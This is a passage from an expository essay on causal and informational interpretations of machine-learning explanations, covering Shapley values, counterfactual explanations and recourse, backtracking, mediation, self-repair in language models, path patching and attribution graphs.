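Chen and colleagues also used data from 25,535 people to train a model that predicts death within five years without using body mass index. When they still listed body mass index among the features, conditional values gave it credit and gave the other features less. They see this as a way to detect bias, since a model can rely on a sensitive feature through other features correlated with it.

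Later work hasn't settled on one version. Rozenfeld recommends marginal values and regards their problems as practical, caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation. *shapr* (2025), on a software package for conditional values, warns that marginal values mislead when features are highly dependent. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, but according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used SHAP version for decision trees, compute marginal values by default. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws each missing feature separately, which makes unrealistic inputs even more common. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, recommend that anyone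 who publishes attributions state which version of v they used.

That is good advice, because the versions measure different things. Only the marginal version measures how the output changes when someone changes an input and nothing else. The causal version measures how the output changes when someone changes the world, provided the assumed graph is right. The conditional version measures how much our expectation of the output shifts as we learn the features, so it is an informational explanation. It can reveal a proxy for race, but it shouldn't be read as the effect of changing anything.

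### When a model's effect indicates a cause in the world

Even a correct account of what an input does to a model may say little about what the corresponding property does in the world. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrates eaten, in grams, and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise. Ignoring the noise, a reading of 129 is what we would expect from a healthy patient who ate 110 grams, or from a diabetic patient who ate 10. A good model therefore predicts a lower risk of diabetes when C is higher. Conditional Shapley values give large breakfasts a negative score, as if they protected against the disease.

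The model does respond to C in this way, so intervening on its inputs would confirm the negative effect. But it would be a mistake to read the effect as a fact about breakfast, because C and Y are independent. They become associated only once we know G, which both of them cause. Statisticians call G a collider and the association collider bias.

Martin and Haufe propose replacing v with a measure that intervenes on the other features before observing the one of interest. If someone sets G by hand, it no longer provides information about diabetes, so C no longer helps to interpret G and gets a score of zero. Glucose still gets a positive score, although high glucose is an effect of diabetes in this example. The measure therefore removes one kind of misleading association but doesn't identify causes.

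Changing one of a model's inputs sometimes shows how that feature affects the real outcome. To draw a partial dependence plot, a researcher sets one input to each of its values in turn, leaves the other inputs unchanged, and averages the outputs for each value. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that such a plot shows the input's direct effect on the model's output. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) cites a result by Zhao and Hastie that the plot also estimates the feature's effect on the real outcome if the other features satisfy Pearl's back-door criterion. This is because the plot averages the model's output over the other features, which gives the back-door formula if the model has learned the average outcome for every combination of features. In the diabetes example, the criterion fails for C because the other feature, G, is an effect of C.

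Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study the average change in a model's prediction when one yes-or-no feature switches from 0 to 1 and the others stay the same. They prove that this change is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, under four conditions:

1. The data are faithful to the causal graph, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph implies it.
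2. The model reproduces the true probability of the outcome for every combination of features.
3. There are no unobserved variables.
4. None of the features is an effect of the outcome.

Glucose violates the fourth condition. The exclusive-or of two fair coins violates the first, because each coin is a cause of the outcome but independent of it. An indirect cause gets zero because it adds nothing once the model has the direct causes as inputs.

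Cheng and colleagues then relax the third condition. If every unobserved direct cause has an observed cause or an observed effect, the model can use these as substitutes, but false positives appear. Suppose an unrecorded infection leads to a complication, and the model receives the patient's temperature and recent exercise. Infection and exercise both raise temperature, so the model would use exercise to correct the temperature reading, much as the diabetes model uses breakfast. Cheng and colleagues suggest discarding any feature that is independent of the outcome, which would remove exercise. Other false positives remain, because hidden variables can make a feature correlate with the outcome without causing it.

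In simulations with 40 to 80 variables, the features with nonzero effects matched the true direct causes almost perfectly when no variables were hidden. With two to six hidden variables that had observed substitutes, average agreement ranged from 84% to 99%. With six hidden direct causes that had no substitutes, average agreement was about 70%.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model relies on direct causes. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on simulated insurance claims, and both were 98.6% accurate. In one model, the six features with the largest effects were all direct causes of the cost, such as damage to the car. In the other, features for accident severity ranked fourth and fifth, although severity affected the cost only through other variables.

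Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, estimate effects in the world directly rather than through a predictive model. They generated many artificial datasets from known causal models, then trained a network to predict from a dataset how much intervening on each feature would change the outcome. In one test case, X1 affects X2 and X2 affects the outcome. A standard Shapley analysis of a predictive model gave X1 little importance because the model could rely on X2, but FADO detected X1's effect. In another case, a feature caused by the outcome was a strong predictor, and FADO correctly estimated its effect as near zero.

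On new datasets from linear causal models, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects, compared with 0.62 for estimates based only on each feature's correlation with the outcome. With hidden common causes, FADO's correlation dropped to 0.74. Some datasets fit several causal models equally well, for example when all the relationships are linear and all the noise follows a bell curve, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help tell the models apart. Flaxman and colleagues show that the ideal estimate would then converge to an average of the effects in the causal models that fit, weighted by how common each model was in the training data.

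## Is a counterfactual explanation of a classifier a causal explanation?

Shapley values divide an output among all the features, but a rejected loan applicant may care more about what change would have led to approval. A counterfactual explanation names such a change, for example an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with European data protection law in mind. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without making the lender reveal how its model works.

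### The nearest input with a different output

Each explanation takes the same form: the model gave a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and if those values had been different and everything else the same, the score would have been different. Many changes would usually do. Wachter and colleagues therefore search for an input x′ that is close to the original input x and gives the desired output y′, by minimizing

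λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalizes a wrong output and the second penalizes distance from x. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′, while the model's weights stay fixed. For the distance, they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median distance of feature k from its own median. A change therefore counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. Adding up absolute differences, and not their squares, tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

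Wachter and colleagues tried counterfactual explanations on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For one Black student, the nearest input with an average prediction had an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28 and race changed to white. The network's output therefore depends on race. For the white students, the nearest input left race unchanged, but Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that race was irrelevant to those students' predictions.

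These explanations are interventional, since the researcher overwrites some of the model's inputs, leaves the others alone and looks at the output. In the copied-bit classifier, the nearest input to (1, 1) with a different output is (0, 1). Changing X2 as well would add distance without affecting the output, so the explanation correctly names X1 alone. Many later methods accept only realistic inputs, which can cause the same problem as with Shapley values. If a method ruled out (0, 1), the nearest remaining input with a different output would be (0, 0), and the explanation would also name X2.

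However, an unrestricted search can find changes that explain very little. The same calculation produces adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to see but enough to change the classifier's label. Knowing that such an alteration would change the label hardly helps anyone understand why the original image got the label it did.

### Why the nearest input is not an action

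Wachter and colleagues don't use a causal model of the world. They argue that such models are hard to build and to explain to the public, and that people don't need one to check their data for mistakes using counterfactual explanations. That seems right, since correcting an income that a clerk mistyped would change only the income entry.

An applicant who wants to get a loan by earning more may need a smaller raise than a counterfactual explanation suggests, because a raise can also increase savings. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a lender that adds an applicant's salary to five times their savings and approves the loan if the total reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores $200,000. The nearest input that would be approved has $5,000 more in savings, and another has $25,000 more in salary. But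 people in this example save 30% of their salary, so each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars to the score, and a raise of $10,000 is enough.

| | Salary | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant now | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Change only the savings entry | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| Change only the salary entry | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| Get a raise and let savings follow | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

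Karimi and colleagues measured the effort an action takes by how far the applicant has to move a feature, as a share of that feature's range. By this measure, the raise takes about half as much effort as the extra savings. But the raise also changes the applicant's savings, so it leads to an input farther from the original. A search for the nearest input would therefore miss the action that takes the least effort.

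To predict what an action would do for a particular person, they compute a structural counterfactual in three steps, which come from Pearl:

1. Infer the background conditions from the facts. The rule is savings = 0.3 × salary + U, so this applicant's U is 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. It stands for whatever else affects the applicant's savings.
2. Intervene. Replace the rule for salary with the constant 85,000 and keep the rule for savings.
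3. Recompute everything else. Savings are now 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000, and the score is 225,000.

The result belongs to the top layer of Pearl's ladder, counterfactuals, because the first step uses the applicant's own history. An average over everyone earning $85,000 would ignore that this applicant has slightly more savings than the 30% rule alone would give.

Advice based on the nearest input can also fail. Suppose the advice from a model of rice yields is to plant a paddy on higher ground. The air gets about 1°C colder for every 100 meters of elevation, which might cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues proved that following such advice is generally guaranteed to work only if the features a person changes don't affect other features.

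They also tested their method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man whom the model considered a risky borrower, the nearest input the model would accept was the same man at 38. The action requiring the least effort was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. By their measure, this took 42% less effort than waiting until 38, though that figure depends on how one weighs years against dollars. Across 50 applicants, following advice based on the nearest input took on average 39% more effort than the best action with one type of model and 65% more with another.

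These savings depend on the accuracy of the causal model, whose equations Karimi and colleagues fitted to the data by linear regression. According to a review, *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), nobody can guarantee that an action will succeed unless they know the full causal model. A later method needs only the causal graph to find actions that succeed with high probability.

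The form of the intervention also matters. An applicant who borrows from relatives adds to their savings but still saves 30% of their salary, so replacing the savings equation with a constant would be wrong. Other features, such as a credit score, can change only when other variables change. Karimi and colleagues handle both cases by adjusting the equations and the list of permitted actions.

### Changing the background instead of the laws

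Suppose a court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, riflemen A and B both fire, and the prisoner dies. What would have happened if A had not fired? If A's rifle had jammed, B would still have killed the prisoner. But we could also reason that, since A always fires on the captain's signal, the captain must not have given it, so B would not have fired either and the prisoner would have lived.

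A jammed rifle is an intervention, because it breaks the rule that connects A to the captain. Reasoning back to the captain keeps all the rules and changes a background condition, the court's order. Philosophers call this backtracking, and *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) defines it generally for causal models. For every set of background conditions u, the researcher specifies how probable each alternative u* is, usually favoring alternatives close to u. The researcher then keeps the alternatives under which the supposed fact would be true and works out everything else using the original rules.

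In the loan example, we might ask what would have been different if the applicant had had $30,000 in savings. An intervention would leave the salary at $75,000. With backtracking, the extra $5,000 could come from a higher U (7,500 instead of 2,500), a higher salary (about $91,700), or a bit of both. The answer depends on which changes the researcher considers more probable, and data on applicants generally can't show which are.

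For variables inside a model, backtracking counterfactuals are closer to informational explanations than to causal ones. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that two causal models have the same backtracking counterfactuals if every variable takes the same value in both under all background conditions. For example, if X and Y always match, the backtracking counterfactuals are the same whether X causes Y, Y causes X or something else causes both.

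The same is true of the copied-bit classifier and its twin, in which the output depends on H2 instead of H1. In both networks, if H2 had been 0, the output would have been 0 in the backtracking sense, because H2 could have been 0 only if X1 had been 0. If the researcher makes u* independent of u, the backtracking probability of Y given a supposed value of X is P(Y | X).

*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) interprets backtracking in a similar way, treating a change in a background condition as uncertainty about its value rather than as an intervention. Still, observations alone are not enough for backtracking, because the researcher has to know how the background conditions determine each variable, though not which variables affect which.

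Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend backtracking for diagnosis, to find what would most probably have been different if the classifier had given another output. They don't want it to replace intervention. In *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, de Aguas and Jullum (2026) let the researcher choose which background conditions may differ, so that an explanation doesn't involve irrelevant ones. They trained a classifier to predict from census data whether someone earns over $50,000, then looked at people for whom it predicted a lower income.

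In one test, only the background conditions for education could differ. In the alternatives where the classifier predicted a high income, the average probability that the person had more education was 99.6%. The person also worked longer hours with a probability of 77% and had a different occupation with a probability of 63%. In the assumed causal model, these two differences result from the change in education, so they are not additional changes for the person to make.

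De Aguas and Jullum show that, for a fixed classifier, we can rewrite this kind of explanation as a policy that sets the classifier's inputs. This works because the output depends only on the inputs, so it doesn't matter whether an input changed by intervention or because of a different background. The claim that these inputs would produce that output is therefore interventional, while the claim that we should expect these inputs given that output is an inference from effect to cause.

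### Actual causes and image classifiers

Neither rifleman's shot made a difference by itself, yet both seem to have contributed to the prisoner's death. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation that can deal with such cases. In its current version, which *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) applies to images, a set of values X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

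1. X had the value x, and the outcome occurred.
2. Setting X to some other value would have prevented the outcome, perhaps while holding certain other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the second condition.

The two shots together are an actual cause of the death, so each shot is part of a cause.

In an image classifier, the variables are the pixels and the outcome is the label. An explanation is a smallest set of pixel values that contains part of an actual cause of the label and guarantees the label in every image under consideration, whatever its other pixels are. Suppose a classifier labels an image "bright" if at least two of its three pixels are on, and all three are on. Turning off one pixel doesn't change the label, but turning off any two does, so each pair is an actual cause. Each pair also guarantees the label, so the image has three equally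 good explanations.

The requirement about causes rules out pixels that merely predict the label. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) describes a classifier that labels an image 0 if an even number of its pixels, not counting the first, are 0. The exception is an image in which none of those other pixels is 0, which gets the label 0 only if the first pixel is 0. Learning that the first pixel is 0 therefore makes the label 0 slightly more probable. But in an image where four of the other pixels are 0, changing the first pixel has no effect on the label, so its value is not a cause of the label.

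McMillan's Bayesian interpolants have no such requirement, so "X2 = 1" could be an interpolant in the copied-bit classifier even though it can't be part of an actual cause.

Chockler and Halpern note that pixels may be causally connected and consider this an important subject for future work. Like causal connections between a loan applicant's features, these connections matter for questions about the photographed scene, but not for questions about how the network responds to its inputs.

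### The causes that a counterfactual leaves out

A true counterfactual might still give little understanding of what caused an output. Under Woodward's definition, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while all the other variables stay fixed at some set of values. If an explanation changes only an applicant's income and the decision changes, income is a direct cause of the decision by this definition.

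Suppose instead that the explanation changes both income and marital status. If this is the nearest input that gets the loan, undoing either change would produce a nearer input, which can't get the loan. Switching marital status back while keeping income at its new value would therefore reverse the decision, so marital status also counts as a cause, and so does income by the same reasoning. An exact search for the nearest input always finds at least one cause. An approximate search, or one restricted to realistic inputs, may add features that aren't causes.

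The search may also miss causes, because it stops at the nearest input that changes the output. Perhaps either a small raise or a change of race, with everything else the same, would get an applicant the loan. If the raise counts as the smaller change, race won't appear in the explanation. A lender could ensure that race is left out by choosing a distance measure under which any change of race is enormous. A well-meaning lender might also leave it out by excluding race from the search because applicants can't change it.

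So a counterfactual explanation can be causal and still be a poor basis for contesting a decision. To rule out race as a cause, someone would have to change it alone and in combination with other features, including at values far from the applicant's own. A complete check is feasible only for models with few inputs. The full list of causes would also make poor advice, since it might include paying off $200,000 of debt. It makes sense to give applicants the nearest counterfactuals as advice and to test separately any feature the law forbids a lender to use.

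### Is a model the kind of thing that has causes?

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, objects to all causal language about models. He argues that a trained model is a mathematical function, or an approximation of one, and that we want to understand the function when we ask for an explanation. On this view, a model's output isn't an effect of its input, just as the number 4 isn't an effect of adding 2 and 2. He also argues that models are software, and that software is an abstract specification. The same program can run on many computers, and we can blame a hardware fault when a particular run goes wrong, which would make no sense if the program were identical to the run.

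On this view, outputs still depend on inputs. Buijsman goes through Woodward's conditions for an intervention with the word "cause" removed and finds that changes to a model can satisfy all of them. For instance, a change to the input can affect the output only through the function. He therefore accepts the experiments that researchers run on models, and counterfactuals about different inputs, but thinks they reveal mathematical dependence instead of causation.

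This view has difficulty accounting for why we explain outputs by inputs and not the other way around, because mathematical dependence can run both ways. If a mother shares 23 strawberries equally among three children, we can work out that each gets seven with two left over, and we can also work back from that result to the 23. Wachter's search likewise starts from a desired output and computes an input. Buijsman answers that a program's instructions have an order. A computer carries out the earlier steps first, so overwriting the output during a run doesn't change the input. He is willing to rely on the direction of causation in actual runs to account for the direction of explanations of models.

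This concedes a good deal to the causal view. Adrian Erasmus and colleagues, whom Buijsman quotes, describe the operations in each layer of a medical imaging network as causal processes, and Buijsman agrees that such processes take place in the computer. When a researcher sets H1 to 0, the state of a physical memory changes, which changes later states. A rejected applicant is also asking why the bank's computer gave a certain output on a certain day, which is a question about an event. If a memory fault had altered the score, the abstract function would give the wrong explanation, but an account of the physical run could include the fault.

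The function from inputs to outputs also leaves out facts that researchers want to explain. The copied-bit classifier and its twin compute the same function, but setting H1 to 0 changes the output in only one of them. Buijsman could fairly answer that the specification includes the internal steps, so the two specifications differ. Both sides would then expect the same result from every intervention on a properly working computer, and would disagree mostly about whether to call the dependence causal.

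His view is more convincing for facts that no intervention could change. Suppose a disease is more common among women than men, and a test estimates each person's risk. A theorem by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues implies that, outside a few special cases, the test must have at least one of three flaws: its estimates are systematically too high or too low for one sex, healthy people of one sex get a higher average estimate than healthy people of the other, or people with the disease do. An engineer can change which of these flaws a model has, but the theorem explains why no model avoids all three. Buijsman calls this an explanation by constraint.

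## Do causal effects carry through a chain of variables?

In the last section's loan example, a $10,000 raise increased the applicant's score partly by increasing their savings. Effects in a neural network nearly always pass through intermediate variables like this, so explanations of networks often describe a chain in which the input changes one unit, that unit changes another, and the second unit changes the output. Tests of each link separately can all find an effect even if the first variable has no effect on the last.

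### Direct and indirect effects

A mediator is a variable Z through which X affects Y. Schamberg and colleagues give Pearl's definitions of the effects involved, all of which compare a value x of X with a baseline value x*. Let Z(x) be the value Z would take if X were x.

- The total effect is the change in Y when X goes from x* to x and everything else responds: E[Y | do(x)] − E[Y | do(x*)].
- The controlled direct effect is the same change with Z held at a chosen value z: E[Y | do(x, z)] − E[Y | do(x*, z)].
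- The natural direct effect holds Z at the value it would have had anyway: E[Y | do(x), Z(x*)] − E[Y | do(x*)].
- The natural indirect effect leaves X at the baseline and changes only Z, to the value it would take under x: E[Y | do(x*), Z(x)] − E[Y | do(x*)].

The raise has a total effect of $25,000, of which $10,000 is direct. The other $15,000 is indirect, because the raise increases savings by $3,000 and the model multiplies savings by five.

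Direct and indirect effects can also cancel. Doctors suspected that a birth-control pill directly caused blood clots, but the pill also lowers the risk of clots by preventing pregnancy, which makes them more likely. If the two effects were equally large, the pill's total effect on clots would be zero even though both effects were real.

The natural direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect, either. Suppose that Z copies X, and Y is 1 only if X and Z are both 1. When X changes from 0 to 1, Z follows and Y changes from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1. But changing only X or only Z from 0 to 1 leaves Y at 0, so the natural direct and indirect effects are both 0. If Y is instead 1 whenever X or Z is 1, the direct and indirect effects are both 1, and the total effect is still 1.

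In a network, a researcher can measure a natural indirect effect by combining activations from different runs. Jesse Vig and colleagues brought this kind of mediation analysis to language models in 2020, in a study of gender bias, and it is one of the origins of activation patching. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with a model that has to continue "The manager" with "is" rather than "are":

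1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the activation of one component.
2. Run the model on "The manager" and record how strongly it favors "are" over "is".
3. Run it on "The manager" again, but overwrite that component with the saved activation.
4. The change in the preference for "are" is the indirect effect of the plural through that component.

The input stays fixed at "The manager" in steps 2 and 3, so any change in the output must come through the component. In the copied-bit classifier, changing the input from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has a total effect of 1 on the output, with an indirect effect of 1 through H1 and 0 through H2.

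Researchers sometimes replace a component's activation with zero or its average, rather than the value it takes on a changed input. This doesn't measure the effect that a particular input change has through the component. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a vision model whose wiring follows a map of biological neurons, treats substituting zero, average and counterfactual values as ways to address three distinct causal questions.

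### A chain that carries nothing

Suppose Z holds two bits. X is a fair coin that sets the first bit, and a separate fair coin sets the second. Y copies the second bit.

X → Z = (X, coin) → Y = coin

X and Y can each be read exactly from Z, so I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) are both 1 bit. Intervening to flip X changes Z, and intervening to change the second bit of Z changes Y. The causal information flow along each link is also 1 bit. But X has no effect on Y and carries no information about it, because Y doesn't depend on the bit that X sets.

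So even when X affects Z and Z affects Y, X may not affect Y, and the same is true of informational links. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because it sets only an upper limit on how much information about X reaches Y. The problem comes from treating Z as one variable when X affects only its first bit and Y depends only on its second. Describing the bits separately shows that no chain connects X to Y. This is easy with two bits but hard with an activation of several thousand numbers, because nobody knows in advance how to divide it.

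### Why dependence is not transitive

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C, as "taller than" does. Mueller argues that counterfactual dependence in neural networks generally isn't transitive, using an example from Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker wouldn't have ducked if the boulder hadn't rolled, and wouldn't have survived without ducking. But the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved, so the survival doesn't depend on the boulder.

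Mueller uses a set of conditions from Joseph Halpern under which dependence carries from A through B to C. Roughly, one value of A must be enough to fix B at a value that is enough to fix C. A second value of A must fix B at a different value, and these new values of A and B together must change C. The hiker example fails the last condition because the hiker still lives when there is no boulder and no ducking. A second, simpler set of conditions requires that A can produce every value B can take and that every causal path from A to C passes through B.

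Neither set is likely to hold for single neurons in a network. Many neurons influence B at once, so A alone rarely determines B's value. If A and C lie on either side of a layer of n neurons, there are n paths between them, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. Mueller therefore recommends assuming that dependence does not carry through unless B is a bottleneck that all of A's influence on C must pass through. The complete state of a layer could be a bottleneck, but it is too large to interpret. There is no reason to expect bottlenecks among single neurons.

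Even with a bottleneck, X can affect Z and Z can affect Y without X affecting Y. In the two-bit chain, X can affect Y only through Z, but X can set only half of Z, so the chain meets the second of Halpern's simpler conditions and fails the first. A complete layer has the same problem. Changing a word in a prompt can change the layer, which determines the answer, and still leave the answer the same. A bottleneck rules out a second route that cancels the first, like the one in the hiker's case, but it doesn't guarantee that later layers use the part of the activation that changed.

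Mueller considers the objection that these examples involve all-or-nothing events, while effects in networks come in degrees. The same problem arises with effects that come in degrees, because A can strongly influence B, and B can strongly influence the output, while A barely influences the output. Researchers also tend to treat effects as all-or-nothing by keeping only the components whose effects exceed some threshold.

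An explanation limited to components that affect the output may leave out how the model built its intermediate steps, but a diagram that included every local link would be unreadable. Mueller shows the first problem with a small language model, Pythia 70M, which continues numbered lists. Earlier researchers had found a feature in one of its layers that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in their diagram led to that feature. Mueller used the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. This revealed a route from detectors of particular numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences. It also revealed features that respond to numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the texts used in the test more than how the model counts.

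### Backup causes

The two riflemen in the last section are an example of overdetermination, in which two causes both operate and each is sufficient for the effect. In preemption, one cause operates and prevents a second from operating, but the second would produce the effect if the first failed.

We can build preemption into the copied-bit classifier by adding a backup unit K that is 1 only if X1 is 1 and H1 is 0, and letting the output be 1 if H1 or K is 1. Without an intervention, K is always 0, so it carries no information. If we set H1 to 0 when X1 is 1, K becomes 1 and the output stays at 1. Setting only K to 0 doesn't change the output either. As with redundant copies, the output changes to 0 only if we set both to 0. In this network, measuring information would at least have identified H1.

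Mueller writes that removing one unit at a time would reveal the main cause in such a case but miss the backup. That is true only if the backup is imperfect. His suggested remedy, also activating units when they are inactive, works better here. When X1 is 0, setting either H1 or K to 1 changes the output to 1, so this test reveals both.

Researchers can't test every combination of components, so Mueller suggests using varied data and searching greedily, adding one component at a time to the set being tested. He also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push toward the same output, their effects usually add up, so researchers can detect each one alone.

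By contrast, researchers have repeatedly found preemption. McGrath and colleagues found that removing one attention layer from a language model caused another to compensate, which they named the Hydra effect. They also found that some late layers normally reduce the probability of the model's most likely next word. Compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and so encourages the model to develop backups.

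*Copy Suppression* (2023) examines where such self-repair comes from in a model that completes a sentence with the right person's name. Three attention heads (units that each move information between words) copy the name to the output. The researchers measured how much each later head contributed to the right answer before and after they removed all three. If a head's contribution rose from x to y, its share of the repair was y − x divided by the total rise across all later heads.

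Two heads that normally suppress the name accounted for 39% of the repair. They suppress words that earlier heads are already promoting, so when the promotion stopped, they suppressed the name less. This part of the self-repair involved no spare copy of the mechanism. Other heads acted more like true backups. They attended more to the name once the original three heads were gone, which raised its score.

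This also happens on ordinary text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. Each test replaced a head's output with its output on other text, then compared the drop in the head's direct contribution to the next token's score with the change in that score. If the direct contribution fell by 1 and the score fell by only 0.4, later components had repaired 0.6. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, as did heads in models of other sizes and families, but the repair was imperfect and varied from token to token.

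A head can therefore have a large direct effect and a small total effect. The total effect matters for deciding whether to delete the head, because it includes how the rest of the model compensates for the loss. To explain why the intact model gave its answer, we need to know what the head contributed before anything compensated for it.

### Testing a whole route

Activation patching changes a component's activation for everything downstream of it, while path patching changes it for only one receiver. Barez and colleagues explain that a researcher tests the connection from component i to component j by replacing the activation that i sends to j and measuring the change in the output, while the other receivers still get the original activation. To test a longer route, the researcher passes the altered value along a series of such connections.

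This shows that the two broken chains fail for different reasons. In the two-bit chain, a change in X passed along the route changes the first bit of Z but has no further effect. In the hiker's case, suppose the hiker decides whether to duck as if there were no boulder, while the real boulder keeps rolling. The hiker doesn't duck and dies, so the route from boulder to ducking to survival does carry an effect. The boulder has no total effect on survival only because it also creates the danger that ducking averts.

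| Chain | First link | Second link | Effect along the route | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → H1 → Y in the copied-bit classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| X → Z → Y with two bits | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Boulder → ducking → survival | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, propose path-level tests as an answer to Mueller. They say we can conclude that A affects C if A affects B, B affects C, and the whole path from A to C has an effect. This is true of the effect along that path, but in the hiker example all three conditions hold and A still has no total effect on C.

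Researchers divided each layer of a small language model, GPT-2 small, into 29 parts and removed connections as long as the model's top prediction stayed the same. They then kept the paths that were present when a text required a certain skill, such as repeating an earlier pattern, but absent when they altered the text to no longer require it. Removing the 325 to 622 paths for a skill preserved the original prediction in at most 8% of cases, and usually in 1% or fewer. Removing 500 random paths preserved it in 18% to 30% of cases.

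The skill paths matter more than random ones. But removing the paths for any one skill also destroyed all the other skills, so this test can't show which paths belong to which skill. Chen and colleagues expect some of this, since they believe complex skills contain simpler ones. They also removed the paths from the pruned network, which had already lost many of its alternative routes. Removing them from the full model might have done less damage.

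Testing every connection is slow. One automated method works backward from the output, patches each connection and drops those whose effect falls below a threshold. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates each connection's effect by multiplying the difference between the original and replacement activations by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change. It needs only two runs of the model and one backward pass to score every connection. *FlyHack* compared such estimates with the results of actually replacing each connection. The estimates picked out the important connections whichever replacement value was used, so they can help find a route through the model, but the sizes of the estimated effects were meaningful only for the replacement the method assumed.

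### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced a way to draw the chains behind a single output. The method replaces the neurons between a model's attention layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a trained substitute made of features that are easier to interpret. Only a few features are active at a time, and each can contribute to several later layers. For a given prompt, the researchers add back the substitute's errors and freeze the weights that attention gives to each word. The result reproduces the original model's output on that prompt exactly.

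Each arrow in an attribution graph is a direct effect: the source feature's activation times its weight on the target. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same algorithm, describes it as the source's effect on the target "unmediated by other nodes". Since a full graph can have millions of arrows, the researchers rank features by their influence along all routes. They take the absolute size of every arrow, scale the arrows into each feature so that they sum to 1, and call the resulting table A. The total influence is then

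B = A + A² + A³ + …,

where A² covers routes of two steps, A³ covers routes of three, and so on. Dropping the features with little influence typically cuts their number tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behavior.

This calculation assumes that influence multiplies along a chain. It uses absolute sizes, so two routes that cancel count as two large influences, and the boulder would rank high. Treating features separately helps with the two-bit problem, but the researchers then group related features by hand, and a group containing both bits would again show an arrow from X and an arrow to Y.

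Ameisen and colleagues treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. In one graph, Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the route for the last digit shut down, the route for size was mostly unaffected, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Adding 9 to 9 would give that final 8, but by the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, and the model answered 91.

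Broader tests supported the individual links much better than the long chains built from them. Across 20 prompts, the researchers removed each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. They also made the same changes in the original model and its substitute. One layer later, the resulting changes had a directional similarity of about 0.8 out of 1, but the discrepancies compounded over further layers.

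Some of the agreement is also built into the test. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, a direct arrow is nearly bound to pass when attention is frozen. If A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A therefore tests the graph only through the effect on C and whatever follows it. The researchers often had to push features well below zero to change the output, and they usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. These choices make it easier to confirm that a route exists than to confirm its strength.

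Freezing attention can also remove the most interesting link. In one example, Claude correctly chose 1945 from three labeled options for the year World War II ended. The graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature marking the correct option, but didn't show how the model had identified that option. Graphs also normally leave out inactive features, so a backup like K would not appear. The substitute can shorten a chain too. In one comparison, the average route had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer version and 3.7 with a version that kept the layers separate. The shorter chain is easier to read, but the original model may not follow it.

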